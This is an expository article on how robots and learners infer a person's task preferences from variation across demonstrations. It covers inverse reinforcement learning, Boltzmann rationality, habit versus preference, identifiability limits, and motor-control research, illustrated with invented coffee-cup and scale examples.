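# Inferring essential and incidental task features from variation across human demonstrations

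## What a learner must decide when it copies a person

Learning from demonstration is a family of methods in robotics and machine learning in which a machine works out how to do a task from recordings of a person performing it. The methods let people who cannot program a robot teach it a job. *Learning from Demonstration (Programming by Demonstration)* (Calinon, 2019) describes the usual ways of making the recordings: cameras or motion sensors track the person at work, the person moves the robot's arm through the task by hand, or the person steers the robot remotely, for instance with a joystick. Each recorded performance is called a demonstration.

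Nobody performs a task exactly the same way twice, and many of these methods use the differences. The robot reproduces properties that hardly change from one demonstration to the next and treats those that change a lot as free to vary. Billard, Calinon and colleagues (2008), in *Robot Programming by Demonstration*, wrote that the essential components of a task "should be those that remain unchanged across the various demonstrations".

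Variation across demonstrations can show how much precision a task requires. Calinon points out that dropping a bouillon cube into a pot takes less precision than dropping a sugar cube into a cup. Someone who drops twenty of each will probably scatter the bouillon cubes more widely, and an observer who had never seen a pot or a cup could learn something about their widths from the scatter alone. But people are also consistent for reasons unrelated to the task, and careless about things that matter to them, so an observer who sees only the demonstrations has to work out which patterns reflect what the task requires.

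### The question of what to imitate

Roboticists commonly divide the problem of copying into four questions: what to imitate, how to imitate it, when, and whom. Billard and colleagues noted in 2008 that researchers had left the last two largely unexplored. The question of how to imitate arises because bodies differ. A robot with a short arm, for example, must find its own way to reach what a person reaches easily. Deciding what to imitate means choosing which parts of the performance the robot should reproduce. Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, in *Solving the Correspondence Problem in Robotic Imitation across Embodiments*, add a fifth question, how to judge whether an imitation has succeeded.

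Breazeal and Scassellati, in *Challenges in Building Robots That Imitate People*, illustrate the difficulty with a man who shows a robot how to open a glass jar. He sets the jar on a table, rubs his hands together, grips the jar and the lid, and starts to unscrew. Halfway through, he wipes his brow and glances at the robot before continuing. Unscrewing the lid is part of the task, glancing at the robot is part of the teaching, and wiping his brow is part of neither. Repeated demonstrations would help the robot identify some of the incidental actions. If the man wipes his brow in only one demonstration out of five, the robot has reason to leave that out. But if he is a good teacher, he will glance at the robot every time, so the glance will look as constant as the unscrewing.

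The answer also depends on how finely the learner describes the performance. Alissandrakis and colleagues simulated a chessboard on which one piece tries to follow the random walk of another, such as a knight following a queen. The knight can aim only for the queen's final square, match the displacement of each of the queen's moves in turn, or try to follow every square the queen crosses. Each is a reasonable meaning of "doing the same thing", and someone has to choose among them before comparing repeated performances.

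In *On Learning, Representing and Generalizing a Task in a Humanoid Robot*, Calinon, Guenter and Billard use the example of a robot that learns from repeated demonstrations to move a white chess queen two squares forward. The hand starts from different places, so its paths towards the queen differ widely. Once it holds the queen, its paths closely agree because it has to avoid the other pieces. The method fits bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions to the recorded movements and treats the part where they agree as the part to preserve.

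### Trajectories, features and spread

A trajectory is the sequence of positions or states that one performance passes through. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) writes it as a sequence of feature sets, φ₀ to φ_T, one for each moment. A feature is any measurable property, such as a joint's angle or a pixel's colour. The paper separates the trajectory from the context, which is the circumstances of a demonstration, such as where the objects are. The context typically stays fixed during the performance.

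To compare whole performances, a learner can condense each feature to one number per demonstration and measure how much that number varies. The usual measure is the sample variance, which is the sum of the n numbers' squared distances from their mean, divided by n − 1. Dividing by n would underestimate the variance on average, because the mean is calculated from the same numbers. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a consistent feature has a low variance and a high precision.

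### Five cups of coffee

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person teaching a robot to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table. As an invented example in that setting, suppose that the person carries the cup past a vase and a laptop five times, and that the learner measures four features: the cup's greatest tilt, its sideways position when it passes the vase (measured from the table's edge), its height above the table, and its closest distance from the laptop.

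| Feature | Five demonstrations | Mean | Variance | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt (degrees) | 2, 1, 3, 2, 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Sideways position (cm) | 10, 11, 10, 9, 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Height (cm) | 8, 14, 11, 17, 10 | 12 | 12.5 | 0.08 |
| Distance from laptop (cm) | 12, 30, 21, 39, 18 | 24 | 112.5 | 0.009 |

For tilt, the differences from the mean are 0, −1, 1, 0 and 0. Their squares add up to 2, and dividing by 4 gives 0.5.

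Because the example is invented, we can stipulate what is true of the person. They care about tilt, because they do not want to spill the coffee. The sideways position is only a habit, because the vase stands well clear of the 10 cm line and a line at 15 or 20 cm would have worked as well. They do not care about height. Distance from the laptop matters to them, but they neglected it while they were busy holding the cup level.

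A preference is what a person cares about and would act on if the circumstances changed. A habit is a tendency to repeat past behaviour in a familiar context, whether or not it still serves a preference. Following the 10 cm line is a habit. It may once have had a purpose, such as avoiding a lamp in the middle of the table, but the person would now carry the cup round a pile of books placed on the line without minding. Keeping the cup away from the laptop is a preference, because the person would go out of their way to do so if somebody moved the laptop into the cup's path and reminded them of it.

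A learner that relies only on variance keeps tilt and sideways position fixed and lets height and laptop distance vary. This is right for tilt and height but wrong for the other two. The learner stays on the 10 cm line unnecessarily, which is harmless unless the vase is on that line, and it may pass the cup over the keyboard.

Examining the individual columns more closely would not have prevented this. The tilt and sideways figures deviate from their means by the same amounts, in a different order. The height and laptop figures match even more closely, since each laptop distance is three times the corresponding height, minus 12. Indifference and neglect have therefore produced the same data, apart from the unit and the starting point. Merker and colleagues make the general point that a robot cannot tell from demonstrations alone whether a varying feature was unimportant or whether the demonstrator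 failed to convey how to handle it.

The variances also depend on the units of measurement, a weakness that a learner can repair. The 0.5 for tilt is in square degrees and the 0.5 for sideways position is in square centimetres, so the two can't be compared even though the numbers match. In millimetres the sideways variance would be 50, four times the figure for height, though the cup would have followed the same path. Dividing the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) by the mean removes the units but creates another problem. This gives 35% for tilt and 29% for height, so tilt now seems less consistent than height, only because a level cup has an average tilt close to zero.

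The learner needs some idea of how much each feature would vary if nobody attended to it. Merker and colleagues get this by simulating trajectories under many reward functions, some that weight the feature and some that ignore it, and recording the variances in both conditions. For the cup, suppose that careless carrying would produce variances of 50 for tilt, 25 for sideways position, 15 for height and 120 for laptop distance. Dividing the observed variances by these gives 0.01, 0.02, 0.83 and 0.94. The results are now comparable across features, but they sort the features exactly as before, with the same two mistakes.

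### Three meanings of "essential"

Part of the confusion comes from using "essential" in different senses. A feature may be essential because the outcome depends on it. Coffee spills past a certain tilt, whoever is carrying the cup. A feature may also be essential because it matters to the person. A cup carried over the keyboard would arrive just as full, but the owner does not want it there. People sometimes also call a feature "essential" only because a person always shows it, as with the 10 cm line. "Consistent" is a better word for such a feature, since it leaves open whether changing it would matter.

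A feature can be essential in more than one of these senses, as tilt is, but each sense requires different evidence. A learner can test whether the outcome depends on a feature by changing the feature and observing the outcome. Finding out whether the person cares about the feature requires knowing what they would do, or accept, in other circumstances. Five recordings from one context show only that the person did it all five times in that context.

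Billard and colleagues use all three senses. They propose a "metric of imitation", a set of weights for how much it matters to reproduce each component of a skill, and describe it as a way of expressing the user's intentions in numbers. They report that one common way to find the weights is to look for what stays unchanged. This means inferring what the task requires, and then what the person intends, from what the person always does. The inference is often safe when the demonstrator is skilled, the conditions vary between demonstrations and the features are the right ones. In the cup example, the vase and the laptop never moved, so the demonstrations never tested the person's habit.

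### From copying behaviour to inferring preferences

A learner can copy a person without inferring their intentions. In behaviour cloning, it learns directly which action the person takes in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the person's preferences, which it represents as a reward function, a numerical score of behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the task as inferring this function from an agent's observed behaviour or from its policy, the rule by which the agent picks actions.

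In many robotics papers, including Merker and colleagues', the score is a weighted sum of features. Suppose the person with the cup subtracts 5 points for each degree of tilt, adds 1 point for each centimetre of distance from the laptop, and gives the other features no weight. Their five performances then score 2, 25, 6, 29 and 8, so by their own standards the fourth was far better than the first. A learner that assumed they were always doing their best would have to explain the low scores, and could most easily do so by concluding that distance from the laptop hardly matters to them.

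A learner goes to this trouble because circumstances change. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts a copied policy, which depends on the conditions it was trained in, with a reward, which can in principle carry over to new ones. Economists have long worked on the same problem. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which for years has had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied so little that no one could tell from past records what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues therefore used car owners' behaviour under the high tax to estimate what they want, then computed how they would behave under lower taxes.

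*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, calls this inference ill-posed because several reward functions can lead to the same best behaviour. A score that penalises every departure from the 10 cm line fits the five cups well, but so does a score that ignores the line, if habit keeps the person on it. The two scores favour different actions only once something blocks the line.

The number of preferences a person might have grows quickly with the number of features. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) simulate a robot handing over a coffee mug and describe its behaviour by five features. A person may want more of each feature, want less of it, or not care, which makes 3⁵ = 243 combinations, or 242 excluding the case where the person cares about none of them. They observe that a single demonstration may fit a wish to stay close to the human, a wish to avoid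 the laptop, both, or a preference for curved paths.

### When nothing outside the behaviour can settle it

A robot carrying a cup of coffee can find mistakes about what affects the outcome by trying a different path. If the cup arrives full, the original path was not needed. The demonstrations don't include this test, and its result may not show whether the robot succeeded. Breazeal and Scassellati ask whether a robot has succeeded if it turns the lid but leaves it on the jar, pulls the lid off, or smashes the jar. An open jar is easy to recognise, but whether a smashed one counts as success depends on what the person wanted. The laptop raises the same difficulty, because its owner may mind even if nothing spills.

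The difficulty grows when the aim is to learn a person's values. *What is narrow value learning?* distinguishes two goals. Narrow value learning seeks behaviour that people want within a limited domain, and imitation is its simplest form. Ambitious value learning seeks the standards by which people judge situations to be good, in order to apply them to situations nobody has met. According to the essay, people have not yet developed standards for those situations, so a learner would have nothing to check its answer against.

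Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) describe inferring rewards from behaviour as central to value alignment, the effort to give AI systems the objectives that people actually have. They add that this inference relies on a model of how people behave given what they want, and that decades of research have not produced an accurate one. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the true relationship between preferences and behaviour is much more complex than any model in current use. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano urges researchers to take particular care in modelling mistakes, because to do better than the person it learns from, a learner must somehow separate the good part of human decisions from the bad.

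Such a model should include habit and neglect, which are hard to detect outside the laboratory. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its routes by 16 to 24%. But a trip record may not distinguish a driver who likes a bridge from one who has always taken it. Similarly, if someone phones a parent every Sunday, affection, duty and routine would all produce the same list of calls, and another person who phones at irregular intervals may care just as much. The call goes through in every case, so the motive can't be inferred from its success. A Sunday when the phone is out of order would be more informative, because the caller would have to decide whether to go and find another.

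## What the mathematics allows one to infer from consistency

A learner that keeps consistent features fixed assumes that people vary a feature less when they care about it more. A simple model of human error supports this assumption and also shows what we cannot infer about a person from how much a feature varies. We illustrate the formulas with the coffee cup example again, but its numbers are invented, so the results are not evidence of how people behave.

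### From caring to consistency

Suppose that a person wants a feature φ, such as the tilt of the cup, to have the value φ*. A departure from φ* costs them w(φ − φ*)² points, where the weight w expresses how much they care. The person also makes mistakes. A common model of mistakes, known as Boltzmann rationality or noisy rationality, allows people to do anything but makes behaviour exponentially rarer as its cost rises. The probability density of φ is then proportional to

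exp(−βw(φ − φ*)²).

The attention parameter β measures how reliably the person acts on this preference while demonstrating. If β is zero, every value of φ is equally likely, and if β is very large, the person hardly ever departs from φ*.

This is a bell curve centred on φ*. A bell curve with variance σ² has a density proportional to exp(−(φ − φ*)²/(2σ²)), so setting the two exponents equal gives

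variance = 1/(2βw) and precision = 2βw.

A person who cares twice as much, and gives the same attention, will show half the variance. In optimal feedback control, a theory of how the brain steers movement, a similar link between caring and variance follows from the effort of correcting errors.

The variance depends on β and w only through their product. Tilt had a variance of 0.5 in the five demonstrations, so βw = 1, which is consistent with w = 1 and β = 1 or with w = 10 and β = 0.1. Distance from the laptop had a variance of 112.5, so βw is about 0.0044. The person may hardly care about the laptop, or may care about it with a weight of w = 1 but have attended to it very little. More demonstrations would give a more precise estimate of the product but would not help separate β from w.

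The same ambiguity affects long sequences of decisions. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a noisily rational agent's behaviour depends on the reward only through its product with the inverse temperature, which corresponds to β. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, notes that rescaling the reward can have the same effect on behaviour as changing the noise level.

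The ambiguity does little harm if β is the same for every feature, because β then cancels when the learner compares two features. The precisions still show how the person would trade one against the other. But attention may differ between features, as it did for the person who was busy keeping the cup level. Merker and colleagues allow for this by giving each feature its own β. The relative weights are then no longer identifiable, meaning the data do not determine them uniquely.

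Five demonstrations don't even determine the product βw very well. If tilt follows a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for its variance runs from about 0.18 to 4.1, which gives a range of 0.12 to 2.8 for βw. The formula also assumes that an indifferent person would produce every value equally often. That assumption fails if, for example, the cup has to pass through a narrow gap between the vase and a wall, which would keep its path steady whatever the person wanted.

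### Learning from averages

Many methods for learning rewards do not measure the spread separately. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced one of the best known. The method scores a path by a weighted sum of its features and makes the path's probability proportional to the exponential of the score. The learner adjusts the weights until the model's predicted average for each feature matches the average in the demonstrations. Many distributions of paths would have the right averages, and the method picks the one with the greatest entropy, which adds no further preferences between paths.

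Ziebart and colleagues used maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to model 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh from more than 100,000 miles of GPS records. They described each route by 22 features, such as the miles of interstate and the number of hard left turns. On held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's, compared with 72.4% for a model that predicted the fastest route.

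The learner uses the difference between the person's average and the average of somebody indifferent, so consistency has no separate influence on the weights. The person with the cup passed the laptop at widely varying distances that averaged 24 cm. If someone had passed it at exactly 24 cm every time, the learner would give the same weight to that feature, other things being equal.

This can lead to conclusions quite different from those of a comparison of variances. Suppose the cup can pass the vase anywhere between 0 and 20 cm from the table's edge. An indifferent person would average 10 cm, which is also the average in the five demonstrations, so the weight for sideways position is zero, however closely the person keeps to the line. Zero is correct if keeping to the line is only a habit, but someone who insisted on the 10 cm line would get the same weight.

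From an average tilt of only 2 degrees, the learner correctly infers that the person dislikes tilting the cup, but it gets the spread wrong. If all tilts from zero upwards were equally available, the fitted distribution would have a variance of 4, eight times the observed variance.

To make the method match the variance as well, a researcher can add φ² to the features. The variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, so a model that matches the averages of φ and φ² also matches the variance. The score then contains θ₁φ + θ₂φ², where θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights. When θ₂ is negative, this is the same quadratic penalty as before, with βw = −θ₂. For instance, a feature with a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.5 gets θ₁ = 4 and θ₂ = −1. Ziebart and colleagues add up their features along a path, so the researcher has to square the total tilt rather than add up the squared tilts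 at each moment.

If a person's true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features, a learner that matches the person's average feature values earns the same reward on average, whatever the weights are. The learner can therefore imitate the person successfully in the original setting without having found out what they care about.

### Adding a habit

Suppose a second person carries coffee past the vase, and their five passes look the same as the first person's, with an average of 10 cm and a variance of 0.5. The first person followed the line purely from habit, but the second has both a habit and a preference for leaving a certain gap beside the vase.

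Let the habit pull the cup towards a position h with precision p_h, and let the preference pull it towards a position g with precision p_g. If the two pulls act together, the density of the position x is proportional to the product of two bell curves:

exp(−½p_h(x − h)² − ½p_g(x − g)²).

Expanding the squares and collecting the terms in x gives a single bell curve, with

precision = p_h + p_g and mean = (p_h·h + p_g·g)/(p_h + p_g).

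The precisions add, and the mean lies between the two positions, nearer to the one with the higher precision. At the original table, h and g are both 10 cm, and a variance of 0.5 cm² means a total precision of 2 per cm². That total might come entirely from habit, entirely from preference, or from any mixture of the two. No number of further demonstrations at the same table would allow the learner to determine which.

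Suppose somebody moves the vase 4 cm further from the edge. The preferred position moves to 14 cm, the habit stays at 10 cm, and the average path moves to 11 cm. The path moved a quarter as far as the vase, so the preference supplies a quarter of the total precision, which gives p_g = 0.5 and p_h = 1.5. As a check, (1.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 14)/2 = 11.

The answer relies on three assumptions. The first is that the habit does not move. If the person habitually keeps a fixed distance from the vase rather than following a line on the table, the habit moves with the vase and the learner counts it as a preference. The second is that the preferred position moves as far as the vase does. If it moved only 2 cm, the same 1 cm shift would mean that p_g and p_h are both 1. The third is that neither precision changes. The person may pay more attention to the gap when the vase is in a new place. A narrower spread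 would reveal this, unless the habit weakened by the same amount.

Multiplying the two curves is an assumption as well. The person might instead follow the habit on three trips out of four and the preference on the fourth. The average would still be 11 cm, but the paths would cluster around 10 and 14 cm, and the variance would rise to 3.5. In this case the spread does help tell the explanations apart.

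| Explanation of the second person's path | Average after the vase moves (cm) | Variance after the vase moves (cm²) |
|---|---|---|
| Habit only | 10 | 0.5 |
| Preference for the gap only | 14 | 0.5 |
| Habit (1.5) and preference (0.5) acting together | 11 | 0.5 |
| Habit on three trips in four, preference on the fourth | 11 | 3.5 |
| Two preferences, for the old line (1.5) and for the gap (0.5) | 11 | 0.5 |

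A learner would also need more than a few passes. With five before the move and five after it, the 95% confidence interval for the shift runs from about zero to 2 cm, which is compatible with both pure habit and a preference that supplies half the precision. Twenty passes on each side would narrow the interval to about 0.5 to 1.5 cm.

The last row of the table describes a person who values the old line for its own sake, perhaps because they like the pattern of the wood there. They have no habit, but they produce exactly the same paths as the person in the third row, wherever the vase stands. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains that when two hypotheses make identical predictions, each observation is equally probable under both, so data cannot change their relative probability. The essay compares general relativity with a rival theory that makes the same predictions. A physicist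 who only wants predictions can use either theory, but a robot meant to help needs to know which hypothesis about the person is true, because one person would be glad to have the cup carried along a better route and the other would be sorry to lose the old one.

### Watching people in several environments

Moving the vase is a simple example of a general strategy of observing the same preferences under different conditions. Researchers have worked out in some detail what this strategy can achieve when the learner already knows how preferences lead to behaviour.

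The reward cannot be identified from demonstrations in a single environment. One reason is potential shaping. Suppose we change the reward by adding three points whenever the cup arrives beside the vase and subtracting three whenever it leaves. On every trip that starts and ends elsewhere, these changes cancel, so the person has no reason to act differently. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that two rewards that lead to the same behaviour also lead to the same distribution of data, so no method of estimation can tell them apart.

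An extra assumption can remove the ambiguity. Rawat and Rust report, citing van der Laan and colleagues, that the learner can recover the reward exactly if some policy is known to have an expected reward of zero in every state. For instance, standing still might be known to have zero reward everywhere. Somebody has to supply this knowledge because the record of behaviour doesn't contain it.

Alternatively, the learner can collect data from more environments. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) considered a learner that can choose how actions lead to new states and then watch what the agent does. This learner can recover the reward as fully as theoretically possible, and the number of experiments it needs grows only logarithmically. Real learners rarely have this much control over their environment. For a learner restricted to a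 fixed list of environments, they show that a greedy procedure, which always picks the most informative experiment next, does nearly as well as the best possible plan.

Observing different people can substitute for running different experiments. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that observing several experts can in certain cases identify the reward up to a constant. The experts have to act in environments with different rules or discount future rewards at different rates. The paper also proves that no number of experts can fully identify the reward in environments with exogenous variables, which are circumstances that the agent's actions do not influence. For example, a preference for sunny weather adds the same amount to the value of every action, so it never affects what anyone does.

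Collecting data in only one environment also makes it risky to use the learned reward elsewhere. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that, under the standard models of behaviour, the learned reward may favour the wrong behaviour once the rules of the environment change, even when the model is right. Changing only the starting position does not cause this problem.

These results assume that the learner knows how the person turns preferences into actions. In the vase example, the learner must know that moving the vase changes actions that come from a preference about it but not actions that come from habit. If the learner also has to infer how preferences become actions, extra environments may not help.

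### When the person's way of deciding is unknown

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two unknowns, a reward function and a planner. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all the person's skill, bias, forgetfulness and habit. The learner sees only the policy. To isolate the problem, they assume the learner knows the policy perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that have not yet arisen, so further observation can teach it nothing.

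A planner and a reward function are a compatible pair if the planner, given that reward, returns the observed policy. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because it can always be paired with a planner that ignores its input and returns the observed policy. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. Citing earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, they add that whatever the learner then does, under some reward function its shortfall is at least half the worst possible.

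The usual way out of such results is to prefer simple explanations, but three absurd ones turn out to be very simple. They are known as degenerate pairs, and for the person with the cup they would be as follows:

- The person wants nothing, and has a planner that produces these movements regardless.
- The person wants to make exactly the movements they make, including every drift towards the laptop, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
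- The person wants to avoid exactly the movements they make, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair produces the policy, so a program for the policy need only be slightly longer than a program for the simplest pair. A few short instructions can then build each degenerate pair from the policy, so the degenerate pairs are within a small constant of the shortest description of any compatible pair. The proof requires a programming language in which those instructions are short, since in a contrived language any favoured pair could have a one-letter name.

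A similar argument applies to reversed preferences. If we start with the reward and planner that a sensible observer would choose, and reverse both the reward and the planner's response to it, we get a person who wants the opposite of what they seem to want and is systematically bad at getting it. The reversed pair produces the same behaviour and takes about as long to describe.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confident play that he has the tens. Her call is consistent with both rewards, even though they are exact opposites in this hand. An observer could tell which is true from the steps of her reasoning,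 or from her play in a hand where she knew Bob's cards, but the inference from her play would already rely on assumptions about how people behave.

### Whether simplicity is really powerless

The proof shows that the degenerate pairs are about as simple as any pair can be. A preference for simplicity would mislead a learner only if the sensible pair were also noticeably more complex, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture. They point out that a full account of human bias would need a lot of detail, such as why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. They add that cultures, individuals, and even the same individual at different times disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has yet found a simple rule for separating preferences from errors.

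These arguments show convincingly that the sensible pair is complex, but they are weaker evidence that it is more complex than the behaviour itself. If people really do act by pursuing goals with a limited and biased mind, the shortest description of their behaviour might be a description of those goals and limits. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the sensible pair, because they have to contain the behaviour, and the shortest way to specify the behaviour would be to specify the sensible pair. Similarly, in physics, one can always replace the laws of nature with a single law that lists every event, but few people conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws.

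The result about reversed preferences does not rely on a conjecture, but it depends on what counts as "about as long". A standard simplicity prior halves the weight of a hypothesis for each additional bit in its description. If reversing both parts added ten bits, the reversed pair would start with about a thousandth of the original's weight, so a learner might disregard it. But the proof does not establish which pair would be shorter for a real person, and the answer could change with the language used to describe them.

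Other measures of simplicity do not clearly do better. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours the explanation that the person wants nothing, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours the explanation that the person wants whatever they do. A learner could require the reward and the planner to be similarly complex, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that using one of these absurd explanations in some situations and the other elsewhere could satisfy that requirement. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the degenerate pairs either, although the proof needs a further assumption for two of the three.

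### What modest assumptions can add

People infer one another's preferences every day, and often agree about what somebody wanted and where that person went wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a small number of them, together with enough data, will let machines infer preferences too.

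Such assumptions are easy to propose for the person with the cup. Assuming that people choose what they want more often than what they don't rules out the possibility that this person always takes the worst action. Assuming that the reward depends on a few features, such as tilt and distance, makes it much harder to explain each movement as desired for its own sake. If the learner assumes that people follow a preference more faithfully just after a reminder, it can remind the person about the laptop and see whether they move the cup away. All three assumptions seem reasonable by common sense, but the five recordings could not confirm any of them.

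Human judgement can also supply the missing information directly. Armstrong (2022), in *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases*, warns that systems trained on behaviour may treat people's irrationalities as their values and then pursue them. He would rather have machines learn preferences that somebody has labelled as preferences. In the vase example, the learner could ask the second person whether the old line matters to them. The answer would distinguish the third row of the table from the fifth, if the learner trusts it. But the learner can trust it only so far because, as Armstrong and Mindermann note, even the order of the questions can change what people say about their values.

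A learner might instead try to infer from data how people make decisions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews attempts to do this. Shah and colleagues learned the model of behaviour and the reward in separate steps, and ran into significant practical difficulties. Chan and colleagues found that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that these errors shrink as the models improve, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use an approximate model.

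### How wrong the model may be

No model of behaviour is exactly right, so it matters how much error the inference can tolerate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also by Skalse and Abate, determines this for three common models. The first assumes that people always choose optimally, and the second is Boltzmann rationality. The third, maximum causal entropy, is related to Ziebart and colleagues' method and assumes that people balance reward against keeping their actions random.

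The paper applies two standards of success. The weaker one requires the learned reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward does.

| Model the learner assumes | Errors tolerated if only the best policies matter | Errors tolerated if the whole ranking matters |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | None | The ranking is not recoverable even without error |
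| Boltzmann rationality | Any, provided that the best actions are the likeliest and every action has some chance | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

The tolerance for a wrong β fits the earlier calculation, in which a single β for all features only rescaled the weights. This tolerance does not extend to a person who attends to some features more than others, because uneven attention changes the weights relative to one another.

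Because of habit, a person's behavior can fail to meet even the weaker standard. After the vase moves, the second person prefers to pass at 14 cm but most often passes at 11 cm out of habit, so their best action is no longer their most likely one. A learner that assumed Boltzmann rationality and did not model habits would conclude that they prefer 11 cm. It would have inferred the preferred position correctly at the original table, where habit and preference agreed.

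A learner that is mistaken about how people choose can also infer a preference that doesn't exist. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. Someone who chooses at random among whole routes takes each a third of the time. Someone who chooses at random at every junction takes the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. A learner that assumed the first kind of choice but observed the second would infer that the separate route was better, though the person had no preference.

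The learner also has to know what the person could do and what they knew. Skalse and Abate report that Freedman and colleagues found that wrong assumptions about the available options sometimes had catastrophic effects on the inferred reward. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) point out that a doctor's good decision can look poor if the records omit something the doctor saw. Their method searches for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decisions look optimal. Similarly, if the first person had kept to the 10 cm line because of a damp patch on the table that the camera missed, a sensible precaution would have looked like a habit.

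Beliefs cause a similar problem when circumstances change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much an agent's behaviour reveals about its internal model of the world. Several models may fit the same behaviour, so the paper examines which actions remain possible in a new situation. For some changes, it can still give guarantees.

The sharpest disagreement concerns small errors. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that nearly all models fail if the learner is wrong about the environment's rules or about how steeply the person discounts the future. But it counts any difference in the best policies as a failure, and Skalse and Abate expect that nearly correct values would give nearly correct results. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measures the size of the errors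 using a distance that is zero when two rewards rank all policies alike, so multiplying a reward by 100 makes no difference. It concludes that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reaches a milder conclusion under the stronger assumption that, in every environment, the expert behaves exactly as the model predicts for some reward close to the true one. If the learner is wrong only about β, the expert's shortfall, measured by the true reward, grows at most with the square of the relative error, so the bound for a 10% error is one twenty-fifth of the bound for a 50% error.

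Whether a habit counts as a small error in this sense depends on its strength. A reward for the old line and the gap fits the second person's paths perfectly, wherever the vase stands, but three quarters of the precision comes from the line. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when the assumed model of behaviour is wrong, the reward it implies is still well defined but may not be the agent's own. A learner could therefore settle on a precise, stable reward for the second person that mostly describes their habit.

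## Experiments on human movement

The formula variance = 1/(2βw) implies that people make smaller errors where they care more, but it doesn't explain why. According to research on movement, correcting an error takes effort and adds new error, so a skilled person does better by leaving harmless errors alone.

In the 1920s, the Russian physiologist Nikolai Bernstein recorded experienced blacksmiths striking a chisel with a hammer. The hammer's path varied less between strokes than the movements of the individual joints did, so the joints must have been compensating for one another.

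### Why a skilled person leaves some errors alone

In an older family of theories, the brain first plans a desired trajectory and then tracks it, correcting every departure. Todorov and Jordan (2002), in *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination*, proposed that the brain plans no such trajectory. Under optimal feedback control, the brain turns its current estimate of the body's state into muscle commands, using a rule that approximates the one with the lowest expected cost. The cost combines task errors with effort.

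Todorov and Jordan's *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*, a companion paper, derives the main consequence. Under this principle, the best rule corrects a departure from the average movement only if it interferes with the task. Correcting a harmless departure doesn't help with the task. It takes effort, and it adds noise because the random error in a muscle command grows with the size of the command.

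A task with two variables can show this. Suppose a person has to press on a bathroom scale with both hands so that it reads 20 kg. If the left hand presses with 11 kg and the right with 9 kg, the reading is correct and the person should change nothing. If both press with 11 kg, the reading is 2 kg too high and the person should ease off.

Let e be the error in the total, and let u₁ and u₂ be the changes the person commands in each hand. Suppose that each change comes out with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.4 times its size, the noise level in several of Todorov and Jordan's simulations. Suppose also that effort costs 0.04(u₁² + u₂²), a figure invented for the example. The expected cost is then

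(e + u₁ + u₂)² + (0.16 + 0.04)(u₁² + u₂²),

where 0.16 is the square of 0.4. The cost is lowest when u₁ = u₂ = −e/2.2. Each hand therefore makes a little under half of the correction, and both respond only to the total. With both hands at 11 kg, each eases off by 0.91 kg and the scale reads 20.18 kg on average. Removing the last 0.18 kg would cost more than it is worth.

Suppose the person does this many times, and before the correction each hand varies independently around 10 kg with a variance of 1. The table compares the best rule with one that returns each hand to 10 kg, under the same noise and the same penalty on effort.

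| | No correction | Correct the total only | Return each hand to 10 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the total (kg²) | 2 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Variance of the difference between the hands (kg²) | 2 | 2.13 | 0.28 |
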